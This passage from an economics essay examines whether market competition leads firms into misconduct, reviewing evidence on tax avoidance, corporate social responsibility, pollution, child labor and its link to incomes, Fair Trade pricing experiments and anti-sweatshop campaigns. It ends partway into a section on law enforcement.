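Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that nonprofits will copy for-profit rivals has some support. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), Mark Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to a change in financial incentives where more of the nearby hospitals were for-profit. Responding to a financial incentive isn't necessarily misconduct, so this is evidence that nonprofits imitate their rivals, but not that they imitate their rivals' misconduct.

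A better-known finding about American nursing homes concerns ownership rather than competition. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues studied homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy businesses to resell them at a profit. They estimated that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11 percent. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. A sale leaves a home's rivals largely unchanged, so these results are better evidence for the view that conduct depends on who owns a firm than for Shleifer's theory.

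### Hidden profits

Tax avoidance comes closer to Shleifer's examples, because it saves the firm money and customers seldom know about it. In *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, Cai, Liu and Xiao set out to test his claim on more than 20,000 large and medium-sized Chinese industrial firms between 1995 and 2002. They estimated each firm's profit by subtracting materials, wages, interest and depreciation from its output, then compared it with the profit the firm reported.

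Estimated profits averaged 4.2 percent of a firm's assets, while reported profits averaged only 0.3 percent. The two figures follow different accounting rules, so Cai and colleagues did not treat the whole gap as hidden profit. They instead compared industries and found that a given increase in estimated profit came with a smaller increase in reported profit where competition was stronger. If a firm in an industry with average competition reported a profit of 10 million yuan, an identical firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive might report as little as 8.2 million.

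The method assumes that competition doesn't affect the gap for innocent reasons. But a firm in a crowded industry might be slow to sell what it makes, and so honestly report a low profit despite high output. Cai and colleagues allowed for the share of output that each firm had sold, and the result held. Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, took the same approach, added instrumental variables and the effects of policy changes, and again found more avoidance under competition.

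Cai and colleagues' explanation is that firms hide profits because they need cash to keep up with their rivals' investments, and a firm that falls behind loses more customers in a competitive market. Consistent with this, small firms and firms that had trouble borrowing hid more. The explanation does not involve conscience, so a richer owner with the same scruples might behave better because the firm had other sources of money.

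However, a firm owes profit tax only if it makes a profit, whereas the importer in the coat example owes customs duty on every coat. Competition that eliminates profits therefore also eliminates the reason to hide them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*, argue that competition makes managers keener to avoid tax, because they fear punishment for poor results, but gives shareholders less to gain from avoiding it. They found that avoidance first rose and then fell as competition increased.

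Other studies disagree even about whether competition increases or reduces tax avoidance. Pittman and Podolski (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in import competition reduced firms' effective tax rates by 9 percent, which would lower a 20 percent rate to about 18 percent. A Korean study, *The relation between product market competition and corporate tax avoidance*, found less avoidance in competitive markets, especially at firms with independent boards, and suggested that competition disciplines managers. Some of the avoidance in all these studies may be legal, and not everyone would call it misconduct.

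### Tariff cuts and good deeds

*Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that competition improves conduct. Flammer studied 34 large cuts in American import tariffs during the 1990s, which lowered the tariff from 2.6 to 1.3 percent on average. She matched 254 manufacturers in the affected industries with 254 similar ones in other industries and compared how their conduct changed over the three years after the cuts.

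Her measure came from KLD, a firm that rated companies for socially minded investors. The measure counted strengths such as good employee benefits or environmental programs. The average company had 1.75 of them before the tariff cuts, and companies facing new foreign competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the others, an increase of about 18 to 23 percent. The two groups' counts had changed almost identically over the previous five years, which makes it more plausible that the tariff cuts caused the difference.

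Flammer's explanation is that American companies could not beat foreign rivals on price, so they tried to win the loyalty of customers and workers. Treatment of employees improved most, followed by treatment of customers. Environmental strengths rose only slightly, and those that benefited society at large did not rise. Companies that sold to the public improved about twice as much as those that sold to other businesses.

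KLD also recorded concerns about companies, but Flammer left them out because earlier research had found that subtracting concerns from strengths did not produce a valid measure. A company that opened a child care center and started dumping waste would therefore have scored higher than before. Her companies were also mostly large and publicly traded, with more rent to spend than a small shoemaker. Each had to remain in the data for at least a year after the tariff cut, which excluded any that competition had closed sooner.

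*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* found that in 48 countries between 2002 and 2015, companies did more social responsibility work after competition laws became stricter. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary (2020), the effect was about twice as large in countries that scored above the median on an index of social norms as in the full sample. However, Ioannou and Serafeim (2012) found that companies had lower social performance scores where laws promoted more competition.

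### Pollution

Duanmu, Bu and Pittman, in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, also used tariff cuts but measured something closer to misconduct. Officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu rated factories from green, the best, to black. A factory that broke a basic discharge standard was rated red, and one that did so in more than 60 percent of inspections was rated black. When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, industries previously protected by high tariffs faced the largest increase in foreign competition.

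Factories in those industries then did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition lowered ratings by about three quarters of a point on the five-point scale. This is a large effect, but the evidence is fragile. The effect appeared only after Duanmu and colleagues allowed each city to have its own trend, and even then it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

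Duanmu and colleagues think their result differs from Flammer's because Chinese manufacturers competed mainly on price and their customers would not pay more for cleaner production. The decline was steeper among firms that relied on low costs and milder among those that used advertising to stand out. The Chinese manufacturers were in much the same position as Shleifer's shoemaker, while the large American companies Flammer studied were closer to Nike.

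Researchers have also linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions tests. They measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. They used emissions measured outside the laboratory because, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains, Volkswagen had installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran.

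### Does it depend on what customers want?

Dewatripont and Tirole's distinction between customers who gain from misconduct, ignore it or dislike it offers one way to make sense of these results.

| Customers' attitude | Practice | Study | Conduct as competition increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Lenient emissions tests, New York | Bennett and colleagues | Worse |
| Gain | Lenient car inspections, Sweden | Habte and Holm | Worse |
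| Gain | Inflated bond ratings | Becker and Milbourn | Worse |
| Ignore | Hidden profits, China | Cai and colleagues | Worse |
| Ignore | Tax avoidance, with import competition | Pittman and Podolski | Worse |
| Ignore | Tax avoidance | Li and colleagues | Worse, then better |
| Ignore | Tax avoidance, Korea | *The relation between product market competition and corporate tax avoidance* | Better |
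| Ignore | Pollution, Jiangsu | Duanmu and colleagues | Worse, on weak evidence |
| Dislike | Too few good deeds, United States | Flammer | Better |
| Dislike | Too few good deeds, 48 countries | *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* | Better |

Customers' attitudes seem to explain the results at the two ends of the table. Conduct got worse in every study where customers gained from misconduct, and better in both studies where at least some customers valued good conduct. But these attitudes can't explain why tax avoidance rose with competition in China and fell with it in Korea, since customers in both countries presumably ignored tax avoidance.

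The two ends are also harder to compare than they look, because the studies at the top measured rule-breaking while those at the bottom measured voluntary good works, and a company under pressure could increase both. A fairer test would compare a single kind of misconduct, such as safety violations, in markets where customers could see it and markets where they couldn't.

Some cases are hard to classify. Volkswagen's deception cheated buyers who cared about clean air, but it may have benefited those who cared only about the price and the engine. Dewatripont and Tirole group deceived customers with those who gain, because in both cases misconduct increases the firm's sales. By that rule, customers who bought unsuitable insurance belong at the top of the table, although they were victims of the misconduct.

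Differences within a single study are more persuasive than differences between studies, because the method and the measure stay the same. New York garages were more lenient only with the drivers most likely to leave, and among the companies in Flammer's study, those that sold to the public improved most. Both results suggest that competition makes firms do more of whatever their customers reward.

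### Misconduct that nobody detects

Most records of misconduct include only the firms that got caught. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of inspection stations in 2010, including at least one at every station, and revoked or suspended the licenses of 175, about 1.5 percent of the stations in Bennett and colleagues' data. When officials in Salt Lake City audited stations covertly in 2001, they found almost 10 percent openly testing one car in place of another.

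Undetected cases matter more when the chance of being caught differs from place to place. Suppose 30 of 100 city garages cheat, compared with 20 of 100 rural garages, which face less competition. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten in the city and one in five in the countryside, they will punish three city garages and four rural ones. Anyone who counted only punishments would wrongly conclude that competition makes garages more honest.

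The error can also go in the opposite direction, because recorded misconduct could rise with competition even if actual misconduct did not. A garage that loses customers to a dishonest neighbor has a reason to report that neighbor, and Bennett and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit from monitoring their rivals. A monopolist has no rivals to report its misconduct.

Famous scandals are an even poorer guide, because individual cases can illustrate a theory about competition but can't test it. Thanassoulis points out that British firms mis-sold payment protection insurance, meant to cover borrowers' repayments, in a market with 6,619 active firms in 2008. The banks involved in the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, belonged to panels of 7 to 18 banks.

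Bennett and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues, compared what firms reported with what their cars or output would predict, so they didn't have to rely on punishments to measure misconduct. Their methods can reveal cheating that no inspector noticed, but only as an average over many firms, so they can't identify which garage passed a dirty car or which factory hid its profits. They also depend on the right benchmark. A researcher who judged Volkswagen's diesels by laboratory tests, for example, would have found nothing wrong with them.

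## Whether rising incomes reverse the pressure

Shleifer was optimistic about the long run because competition brings growth. He argued that richer people pay more for ethical conduct and, following Benjamin Friedman, that growth also changes what people think is right. He welcomed this change because he thought norms of cooperation and inclusion were more likely to be efficient than the tribal norms they replace.

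The first claim doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change, because parents who have always hated sending their children to work may become able to stop. Child labor is a good test of the claim because changes in trade policy have raised some poor families' incomes and held back others', and economists have recorded what happened to the children.

### One town, two outcomes

Basu and Van (1998), in *The Economics of Child Labor*, argued that where large numbers of children work, the usual reason is their parents' poverty, not selfishness. Their model makes two main assumptions: parents send a child to work only if the family's other income is very low (the "luxury axiom"), and adults can do the work that children do (the "substitution axiom"). Employers in the model simply hire whoever costs less for the work done, however greedy they are.

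Some historical evidence supports the first assumption. Basu and Van point out that children from better-off families seldom work, even in very poor countries. They also cite Claudia Goldin's analysis of census data from late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, where children were less likely to work if their fathers earned more. In a study of working-class autobiographies, people who had worked as children rarely blamed their parents.

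Suppose a town has a hundred families, each with one adult and one child. A child does half as much work as an adult and earns half as much. Parents send their child to work if an adult's wage is less than $10 a day, and employers pay less when more people are looking for work.

| Who works | Adult's daily wage | Child's daily wage | Family's daily income | What parents choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
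| Adults only | $12.00 | None | $12.00 | Keep the child at home |
| Adults and children | $7.00 | $3.50 | $10.50 | Send the child to work |

The town could stay in either row indefinitely. In the second row, a family that kept its child at home would have only $7 a day, so no family does, although they would all be better off if they all did. (A ban that took every child out of work at once could move the town to the first row, where parents would no longer want to break it.)

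Suppose better tools raise what employers will pay an adult by $2 a day. If the children are already working, the adult wage rises to $9, which is still too low for parents to keep them at home. Once the increase reaches $3, the wage is $10 and parents withdraw their children. Labor then becomes scarce, and the adult wage jumps to $15. In this model, growth can have no effect on child labor for years and then end it quickly.

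The adult wage has to rise from $7 to $10. If it grows by 2 percent a year, that takes about 18 years, by which time a child who was eight at the start would be 26.

Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have gone through these stages. In the early nineteenth century it was too poor to do without child labor, by the middle of the century it could have settled into an outcome with or without it, and by the start of the twentieth only the outcome without it remained. According to the 1851 census, 36.6 percent of boys and 19.9 percent of girls aged 10 to 14 in England and Wales were working. Those rates were higher than in any region in the 1990s except central Africa, even though Britain had been industrializing for decades and Parliament had already restricted children's factory work.

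Not all the evidence fits the luxury axiom. *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor* (Fan, 2011) discusses a "wealth paradox" found in a number of studies, that children in families with more land or other assets sometimes work more. One likely reason is that a family that buys a field or a few goats then has work for a child to do. Fan offers a model in which the paradox and the axiom can both hold. Even so, a rise in income seems a safer remedy when it comes from higher adult wages than from a bigger family business.

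### Rice farmers in Vietnam and protected workers in India

Vietnam restricted rice exports until the 1990s. After it lifted the restrictions, it went from exporting almost no rice to being one of the world's largest exporters, and the price its farmers received rose significantly. Eric Edmonds and Nina Pavcnik used surveys of Vietnamese families to see what happened to their children.

A higher rice price made farming families richer, which could reduce child labor, but it also made an hour of a child's work in the rice fields more valuable, which could increase it. Edmonds and Pavcnik found that child labor fell as the price rose, so the gain in income seems to have mattered more. The article *research changes ideas about children and work* quotes Edmonds as writing that child labor does not appear to vary with a household's spending until the household can meet its food needs, "and it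 then declines dramatically." This pattern is close to the threshold in Basu and Van's model.

In India, freer trade hurt some of the families most directly affected. In August 1991, the government agreed to cut tariffs as a condition of help from the International Monetary Fund during a currency crisis, and the average tariff fell from 83 percent to 30 percent by 1997. *Trade Adjustment and Human Capital Investments* (Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova, 2007) uses data on more than 95,000 rural children aged 10 to 14 to compare districts where many people had worked in industries that lost protection with districts where few had. Hardly anybody had expected the cuts, so families were unlikely to have prepared for them.

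Between 1987 and 2000, school attendance rose by 17 percentage points in districts that lost no tariff protection and by about 15 points in a district with an average loss. Poverty also fell more slowly where the loss was greater. The average loss left a district's poverty rate 2.7 points higher than it would have been with no tariff change. Attendance still rose in almost every district, so families in the affected places mostly fell behind the national trend rather than ending up worse off than before.

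Girls lost the most schooling. Most of the children who missed out on school did not go out to earn money. Some did housework, and others did no work. The increase in work was too small to distinguish from chance. Edmonds and colleagues think families kept children out of school mainly to save on books, uniforms and other school costs, which came to about 7 percent of annual income for the poorest tenth of families.

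This is good evidence that parents' income matters, but it lends little support to Shleifer's account of employers. Owners in the industries that lost protection faced cheaper foreign rivals, which should have tempted them to hire more children. Edmonds and colleagues found little sign that they did, but this is a weak test because few rural children worked for wages.

The study also can't show how the tariff cuts affected India as a whole. If cheaper goods and faster growth helped every district equally, a comparison between districts would miss the benefit. Rural poverty fell from 37 to 24 percent between 1987 and 1999. Assuming the tariff cuts affected children only through poverty, Edmonds and colleagues estimate that this decline explains more than half of the rise in schooling and about a third of the fall in child labor. Shleifer's argument could therefore hold for the country as a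 whole even if it fails in many districts.

Opening to trade brought Vietnam's rice farmers new customers but exposed India's protected industries to new competitors. In both countries, how children fared tracked their parents' incomes. Growth came too late for some Indian children, and literacy lagged in the affected districts among people who were 15 to 19 in 2001, most of whom were past primary-school age by the time the country had grown richer.

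Comparisons between countries also suggest that income matters more than trade. Pavcnik and Edmonds, in *International Trade and Child Labour*, found that a country 10 percent more open to trade than average would have about 7 percent less child labor. In the 2004 version, the remaining association was too weak to distinguish from chance once they allowed for differences in income. The same was true when they looked only at trade between rich and poor countries, or only at poor countries' exports of goods made by unskilled workers. This counts against the suspicion that rich countries have got rid of child labor mainly by importing what children make elsewhere.

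### Child labor since 2000

The worldwide figures are encouraging. *Child Labour* (2025), a joint report by the United Nations agencies for labor (ILO) and children (UNICEF), estimates that 138 million children aged 5 to 17 were in child labor in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000. The term covers work that children are too young to do or that is likely to harm them. The share of children affected fell from 16 percent to 7.8 percent. If it had stayed at 16 percent, population growth would have raised the number to about 280 million. However, the number rose by about 8 million between 2016 and 2020.

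Nearly a quarter of children in low-income countries are in child labor, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in high-income countries. Regional trends fit this pattern less clearly.

| Region | Output per person, 2000 | Output per person, 2024 | Children in child labor, 2008 | Children in child labor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | $6,200 | $16,900 | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $15,400 | $19,500 | 10.0% | 5.5% |
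| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3,200 | $4,400 | 25.3% | 21.5% |

Child labor fell most in Asia and the Pacific, where output grew fastest, as Shleifer would expect. But Latin America was richer than Asia throughout and now has a higher rate of child labor, so income can't be the whole explanation. All three regions also expanded schooling and welfare payments for children, which growth may have helped to pay for but did not guarantee. The ILO and UNICEF warn that the correlation between prosperity and less child labor does not prove causation.

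These totals are also weaker evidence about Shleifer's shoemakers than they seem. Agriculture accounts for 61 percent of child labor, most of it on small family farms, while industry, including mining and construction, accounts for only 13 percent. A girl who weeds her parents' field has no employer who might abandon his principles when a rival cuts prices. The decline since 2000 is therefore mostly evidence about what families do as they grow richer, and it could have happened even if no factory owner became more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

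### What growth does for the shoemaker

Growth may not relieve the pressure on owners. In the shoe district, after every shop had switched to child labor, shoes sold for $9.05, child labor saved $1 a pair, and a typical owner would give up at most half of their income to avoid using it. Suppose the country then grows until each shop sells 2,000 pairs a month instead of 1,000 at the same price. An owner who uses child labor now earns $2,100 a month instead of $1,050, but refusing costs $2,000 instead of $1,000. That is still more than half of the owner's income, so the owner still hires children.

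Ethical conduct is a normal good for this owner, who would now pay up to $1,050 a month for it instead of $525, but its cost has also doubled. Shleifer's assumption is therefore not enough for growth to improve an owner's conduct. The amount an owner will pay has to rise faster than the cost of refusing to use child labor, and much faster where markups are thin. This owner would have to be willing to give up 95 percent of the income that child labor brings.

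So the improvement has to come from people outside the firm. Shleifer had customers and governments in mind, and Basu and Van's model adds parents. If parents earn enough to keep their children at home, employers have to offer higher wages to attract children, until hiring a child saves nothing and even the greediest owners employ only adults.

Few other kinds of misconduct depend on people like these parents, who can withdraw their children from work as incomes rise. When an importer bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff, the taxpayers who lose money can't withhold it from the deal. People who live downstream of a dye works can't keep it from using the river. Growth may therefore end child labor more easily than it ends most other misconduct, so the decline of child labor is not a reliable guide to the future of bribery or pollution.

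Richer people may be willing to pay more to prevent misconduct, but growth also creates more opportunities for it. Customs officers have more chances to take bribes when a country imports more goods. Some misconduct also requires a certain amount of wealth. For example, nobody can inflate a company's earnings to raise its share price in a country without a stock market.

It also matters how much of the growth comes from competition. Shleifer called competition the "fundamental source" of technological progress and wealth, but he didn't try to measure its contribution. Countries also grow because more children finish school or inventors develop better machines, and governments encourage inventors with patents, which protect them from competition for a while.

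If fiercer competition raised wage growth in Basu and Van's town from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, the adult wage would reach $10 in about 14 years instead of 18. Child labor would end roughly four years sooner, but the competition might also cause additional misconduct during those 14 years. Shleifer doesn't provide the numbers needed to judge whether the benefit would outweigh the harm. If competition contributes little to growth, rising incomes may still improve conduct, but little of that improvement would be due to competition.

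### Whether growth changes what people think is right

Friedman's argument is less reassuring than Shleifer's summary of it. Shleifer wrote that people's views of what is ethical change as societies grow richer, which suggests that a rich society can expect to keep its improved morals. But Friedman thinks growth itself matters, not only the standard of living a country has already reached, and the introduction to his 2005 talk in Carnegie Council's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* emphasizes this. By growth he means a rising standard of living for a clear majority of citizens. On this view, a rich country whose incomes stop rising may become less tolerant again.

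Friedman, *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, takes most of its American examples from periods of stagnant or falling incomes. It links these periods to the rise of Jim Crow laws and hostility to immigrants in the 1880s and 1890s, the revival of the Ku Klux Klan and harsh immigration laws in the 1920s, and the militia movement of the 1980s and early 1990s. Friedman accepts that the depression of the 1930s is a major exception, because American society became more open during it. The 1920s are also an awkward example, since the economy as a whole grew quickly for most of the decade, although many farmers did badly.

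With so few episodes and such large exceptions, it is hard to tell whether the pattern is general or reflects the choice of examples. A favorable review of Friedman's book in The American Prospect (2005) quotes his own remark that growth is "hardly the only influence" on social and political development. It also describes his concern that American middle-class living standards had stagnated for most of the previous 30 years. Total output grew considerably over that period, so even in a growing economy the gains may not reach the people whose attitudes they are supposed to improve.

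Friedman also writes mainly about tolerance, fairness and democracy, which are only loosely related to bribery and accounting. A person can become more welcoming to immigrants and still cheat on customs duties. His argument is more relevant to child labor, because factory owners generally hire other people's children. An owner who comes to see a poor family from another region as part of the same community may be more reluctant to employ their daughter.

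People in rich countries may behave better simply because they can afford to, so their conduct can't show whether higher incomes change moral beliefs. When Bartling and colleagues quadrupled their participants' incomes in the laboratory, customers protected bystanders much more, though their moral beliefs seem unlikely to have changed in one session. A proper test would be to ask the same people what they think of bribery or child labor before and after their incomes changed, and compare their answers with those of people whose incomes stayed the same.

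Beliefs may also change after conduct does. Basu and Van describe an idea Hirschman suggested to them in 1995, that much of what people consider moral depends on what they are used to. They give the example of hitting children as a punishment, which some societies regard as natural and others as abominable. If children in a town stopped working for long enough, for whatever reason, its people might come to see child labor as abominable too. Parents who grew up there might then keep their children from working even if an adult's wage fell back to $7.

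## Whether customers will pay for ethical production

Customers can reverse the pressure on firms only if enough of them know how a firm makes its products and will pay at least as much extra as misconduct saves. In the shoe district, child labor saves $1 a pair. Once every shop uses it, shoes sell for $9.05, so a shop that went back to adult workers would have to charge $10.05, or 11 percent more, to earn as much as its rivals. An owner without scruples would need the whole extra dollar to switch back, though one with scruples might accept less.

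Suppose one customer in five would pay the extra dollar, but only half of those customers can tell who made a pair of shoes. The district sells 100,000 pairs a month, so it can sell 10,000 at the higher price, enough for ten of its hundred shops. Those ten owners wouldn't need to care about child labor to hire only adults. The other ninety would face the same prices as before, and an eleventh shop that hired only adults would have to sell its shoes for $9.05.

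### What shoppers say and what they buy

In surveys, most people say they would pay more than 11 percent extra. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) cites a 1999 survey in which 76 percent of Americans said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it did not come from a sweatshop. In a 2006 survey, more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra, or about 16 percent, for Fair Trade coffee. Yet a few years later Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3 percent of the American retail market, and sales of all Fair Trade goods in 2011 came to less than $5 a person.

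Researchers call this mismatch the attitude–behavior gap. Reich (2025), in *Implicit Ethical Consumerism*, points out that people win approval by praising ethical products, which costs nothing. Buying the products usually costs more and may take more effort, and shoppers may doubt that one purchase will make any difference to a large social problem. That doubt gives customers an excuse similar to the replacement argument that sellers use.

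In *Attitude Without Action*, Berberyan, Jastram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 Germans about ethical fashion to look for the causes of the gap between attitudes and purchases. Most of the obstacles that earlier research had blamed did not make the gap more likely. The gap did seem to depend on whether people thought others expected them to buy ethical clothes, and whether they saw any benefit to themselves. If so, shoppers may respond to changes in what their friends think as well as to changes in price.

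### A dollar more for coffee

Records of what people buy are better evidence than surveys, but they can also mislead. In one early experiment, researchers put two groups of identical athletic socks in a department store, labeled one group as made under good working conditions, and varied its price. Hainmueller and colleagues argue that such studies could not separate the appeal of ethical production from the appeal of the label itself, since even a meaningless label can influence shoppers.

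In 2008 and 2009, researchers ran an experiment in 26 New England supermarkets with two Fair Trade coffees sold loose from bins. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and prohibits child and forced labor. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, and the others used a similar label that showed only the brand. Then the stores swapped. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by almost 10 percent.

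Coffee with either label sold at the same price, so this result shows only that customers prefer ethical coffee when it costs nothing extra. In a second experiment, the stores raised both prices by $1 a pound, the same amount the shoemaker needs. The bins carried the words "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!"

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Price increase | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
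| French Roast | $11.99 | 8% | Up 2% |
| Coffee blend | $10.99 | 9% | Down 30% |

Buyers of the French Roast seem to have accepted the increase. The estimate is imprecise, and a fall in sales of about 13 percent would also be consistent with it. But sales records from the previous two years suggest that an 8 percent increase would normally have cost this coffee about a third of its sales, so connecting the higher price with Fair Trade probably made a large difference. (Those records came from weeklong discounts, and customers may react differently to an increase.)

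Buyers of the blend remained as sensitive to its price as ever. The blend had been one of the two cheapest coffees in the bins, and some of its buyers appear to have switched to the other, which still cost $10.99. The shoe district's customers may be more like the blend's buyers than the French Roast buyers, because the district's shops sell much the same shoes and compete on price.

These supermarkets were also unusually promising places to sell ethical goods. They charged high prices and had a reputation for supporting social causes, and 90 percent of the shoppers whom Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed there knew what the Fair Trade label meant. In a 2007 study, only 23 percent of American consumers recognized the label. But the stores raised their prices during a deep recession, when customers were probably less willing than usual to pay more.

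If ethical shopping is a normal good, customers in richer areas should have been more willing to pay the extra dollar. The results on this were inconclusive. Buyers of the French Roast were slightly less sensitive to its price in richer areas, but buyers of the blend were more sensitive.

Ethical producers do not always need customers this generous. The Fair Trade premium was about 20 cents a pound at the time, far less than the dollar the French Roast buyers accepted. Most large American coffee retailers charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffee, presumably because the extra cost was small enough to absorb. The shoemaker has a harder problem, since $1 is a large part of a $9.05 price.

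### Claims that customers cannot check

Customers can stop buying a coffee they dislike, but they can't taste whether a child picked the beans. Economists call this a credence attribute, meaning one that customers can't judge even after using the product. A firm that pays more to produce ethically can advertise the fact, but its rivals can make the same claim without spending the extra money.

Suppose shoes with an "adult-made" label sell for $10.05 and other shoes for $9.05, and anyone can print the label.

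| Who makes the shoes | Label | Price | Cost | Profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Yes | $10.05 | $9.00 | $1.05 |
| Children | No | $9.05 | $8.00 | $1.05 |
| Children | Yes | $10.05 | $8.00 | $2.05 |

The false label nearly doubles the profit from child labor. As more shops print it, customers will stop believing it and stop paying the extra dollar, and the honest shops will again earn almost nothing. Customers' concern for children would have brought false labeling to the district without ending child labor.

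An independent certifier can prevent this if it inspects the shops and customers trust it. But an inspector who visits a workshop may not learn that its owner sends stitching to families to do at home. Even when a label is accurate, the program behind it may do less good than customers expect. Hainmueller and colleagues noted that research on whether Fair Trade actually helped farmers was still crude, partly because farmers who choose to join the program may already differ from those who don't.

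### Cleaner cars

Customers who care about harm may have more influence where competition is strong. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues argue in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023) that a firm can escape a price war by inventing a cleaner product, and that it gains more from escaping when the price war is worse.

Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on cars from two manufacturers. A car costs $20,000 to build, and customers would pay up to $25,000 for one that is a generation cleaner than the alternatives. A manufacturer that invents such a car can charge $25,000, sell 4,000 of them and earn $20 million. Without the invention, its profit depends on how hard the two compete. If they collude, they can also charge $25,000, because the only other sellers have dirtier technology, and each earns $10 million. If they compete until the price falls to $20,000, each earns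 nothing. The invention therefore adds $10 million to a colluding firm's profit and $20 million to a competing firm's.

If customers would pay only $21,000 for the cleaner car, those gains shrink to about $2.4 million and $4.8 million. If they would pay nothing extra, the invention is worth nothing, however fierce the competition. In the model, the chance that a firm develops the cleaner product is

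z = (Δ/κ)(1 − 1/γ^δ)

where Δ measures competition and runs from one half (full collusion) to 1, κ is the difficulty of the research, γ is how many times cleaner the new product is, and δ is how much customers care. The term γ^δ is how many times as much they will pay for it, or 1.25 in the first example. Competition and customers' concern multiply each other, so neither achieves much if the other is weak.

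Aghion and colleagues tested this with the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They counted patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. They measured customers' environmental concern with surveys in 25 countries that asked people whether they would accept higher taxes, higher prices or a lower income to protect the environment. Where concern in a firm's markets rose by one standard deviation, its clean patents grew 16 percent faster than its dirty ones. The difference was 20 percent where competition was one standard deviation stronger, though competition had no clear effect by itself.

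So people meant what they said in these surveys, or at least firms acted as if they did. Firms may also have expected greener voters to demand stricter laws, although Aghion and colleagues accounted for the policies already in force.

They estimate that plausible increases in both concern and competition would encourage clean innovation as much as a 17 percent rise in fuel prices. Almost all of that effect comes from the increase in concern. But during the period, the share of clean patents rose by about 35 percentage points even though environmental concern fell in most of the countries. More expensive fuel and stricter policies explain nearly all of the rise.

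If clean inventions are difficult enough, total pollution in the model can rise despite more clean patents, because competition lowers prices and people buy more cars. Customers also can't reward a clean car unless they can tell it from one that only appears clean, as Volkswagen's diesels did in laboratory tests.

The shoemaker has no similar escape, because nobody can patent the hiring of adults. If one shop did it first, others would follow and any extra profit would disappear. The children would benefit, but the owner would have little reason to go first.

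### Nike's contractors in Indonesia

Customers can also threaten to stop buying from a company that behaves badly. In the early 1990s, activists began to publicize low pay at Indonesian factories that made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Newspapers and television covered the story, and consumer boycotts spread across hundreds of American campuses. The publicity informed customers about conditions they could not have seen for themselves, but only at the suppliers of a few famous brands.

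Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, studied foreign-owned and exporting plants that made textiles, footwear and clothing. Between 1990 and 1996, unskilled workers' real wages rose 20 to 25 percent more at plants in the districts where activists had concentrated than at similar plants elsewhere. Skilled workers' wages showed no such effect, which makes it less likely that unskilled wages rose more just because those plants were doing well.

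Indonesia also sharply raised its minimum wage in these years, under pressure from the United States. Harrison and Scorse estimate that this increased real wages by about 25 percent throughout manufacturing but reduced employment by as much as 10 percentage points. They found no significant loss of jobs from the campaigns. But the final version of the study, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010), found that profits and investment fell at the targeted plants, and that smaller ones were more likely to close.

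An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), found that textile, footwear and clothing exporters raised wages faster than other plants entirely because they complied better with the minimum wage. Compliance was generally poor. In 1995, fewer than 40 percent of Indonesian-owned plants paid their production workers an average wage above the legal minimum. The activists had succeeded largely by getting companies to obey a law the government was failing to enforce.

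Shleifer expected protests to work on Nike because its brand name lets it earn more than a firm in a competitive market would. Nike's labor costs support this view. Factory labor accounted for about 4 percent of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe, or $3.60, so a 25 percent raise would add 90 cents, which Nike could pay without raising its price. By contrast, an owner in the shoe district who refuses to hire children gives up $1 of a $1.05 profit. Harrison and Scorse likewise warn that campaigns may be less effective where many firms compete, margins are thin and no brand is well known, though they did not study such an industry.

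Shleifer was more pessimistic about subcontractors without rents, but the Indonesian factories were subcontractors. Pressure on a brand can evidently reach its suppliers, because the brand can refuse to buy from them. The brand does not necessarily bear the cost, however. The plants' profits fell, which suggests that they bore at least some of it, and Nike had already begun to move production to other low-wage countries. A workshop that sells unbranded shoes is much harder to pressure, since few of its customers would know its name.

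### Customers who prefer misconduct

All these methods assume that customers dislike misconduct once they know about it, but some prefer it, like the drivers who want a lenient inspection. Dewatripont and Tirole explain that a customer may prefer misconduct because the harm falls on other people, as when a dictator buys weapons, or because he gives too much weight to immediate relief, like a patient who wants more opioids than are good for him.

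Better information can protect customers whom a firm has deceived, but it may not change the minds of customers who want the unethical service. A patient may already know the risks of the pills and want them anyway. If every garage had to display the share of cars it passes, a driver with worn brakes could use those figures to find a lenient one.

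## Whether law enforcement removes the cost advantage

A penalty can deter misconduct that customers don't notice, and even misconduct they want. To deter an owner who cares only about money, it has to satisfy

p × F > S

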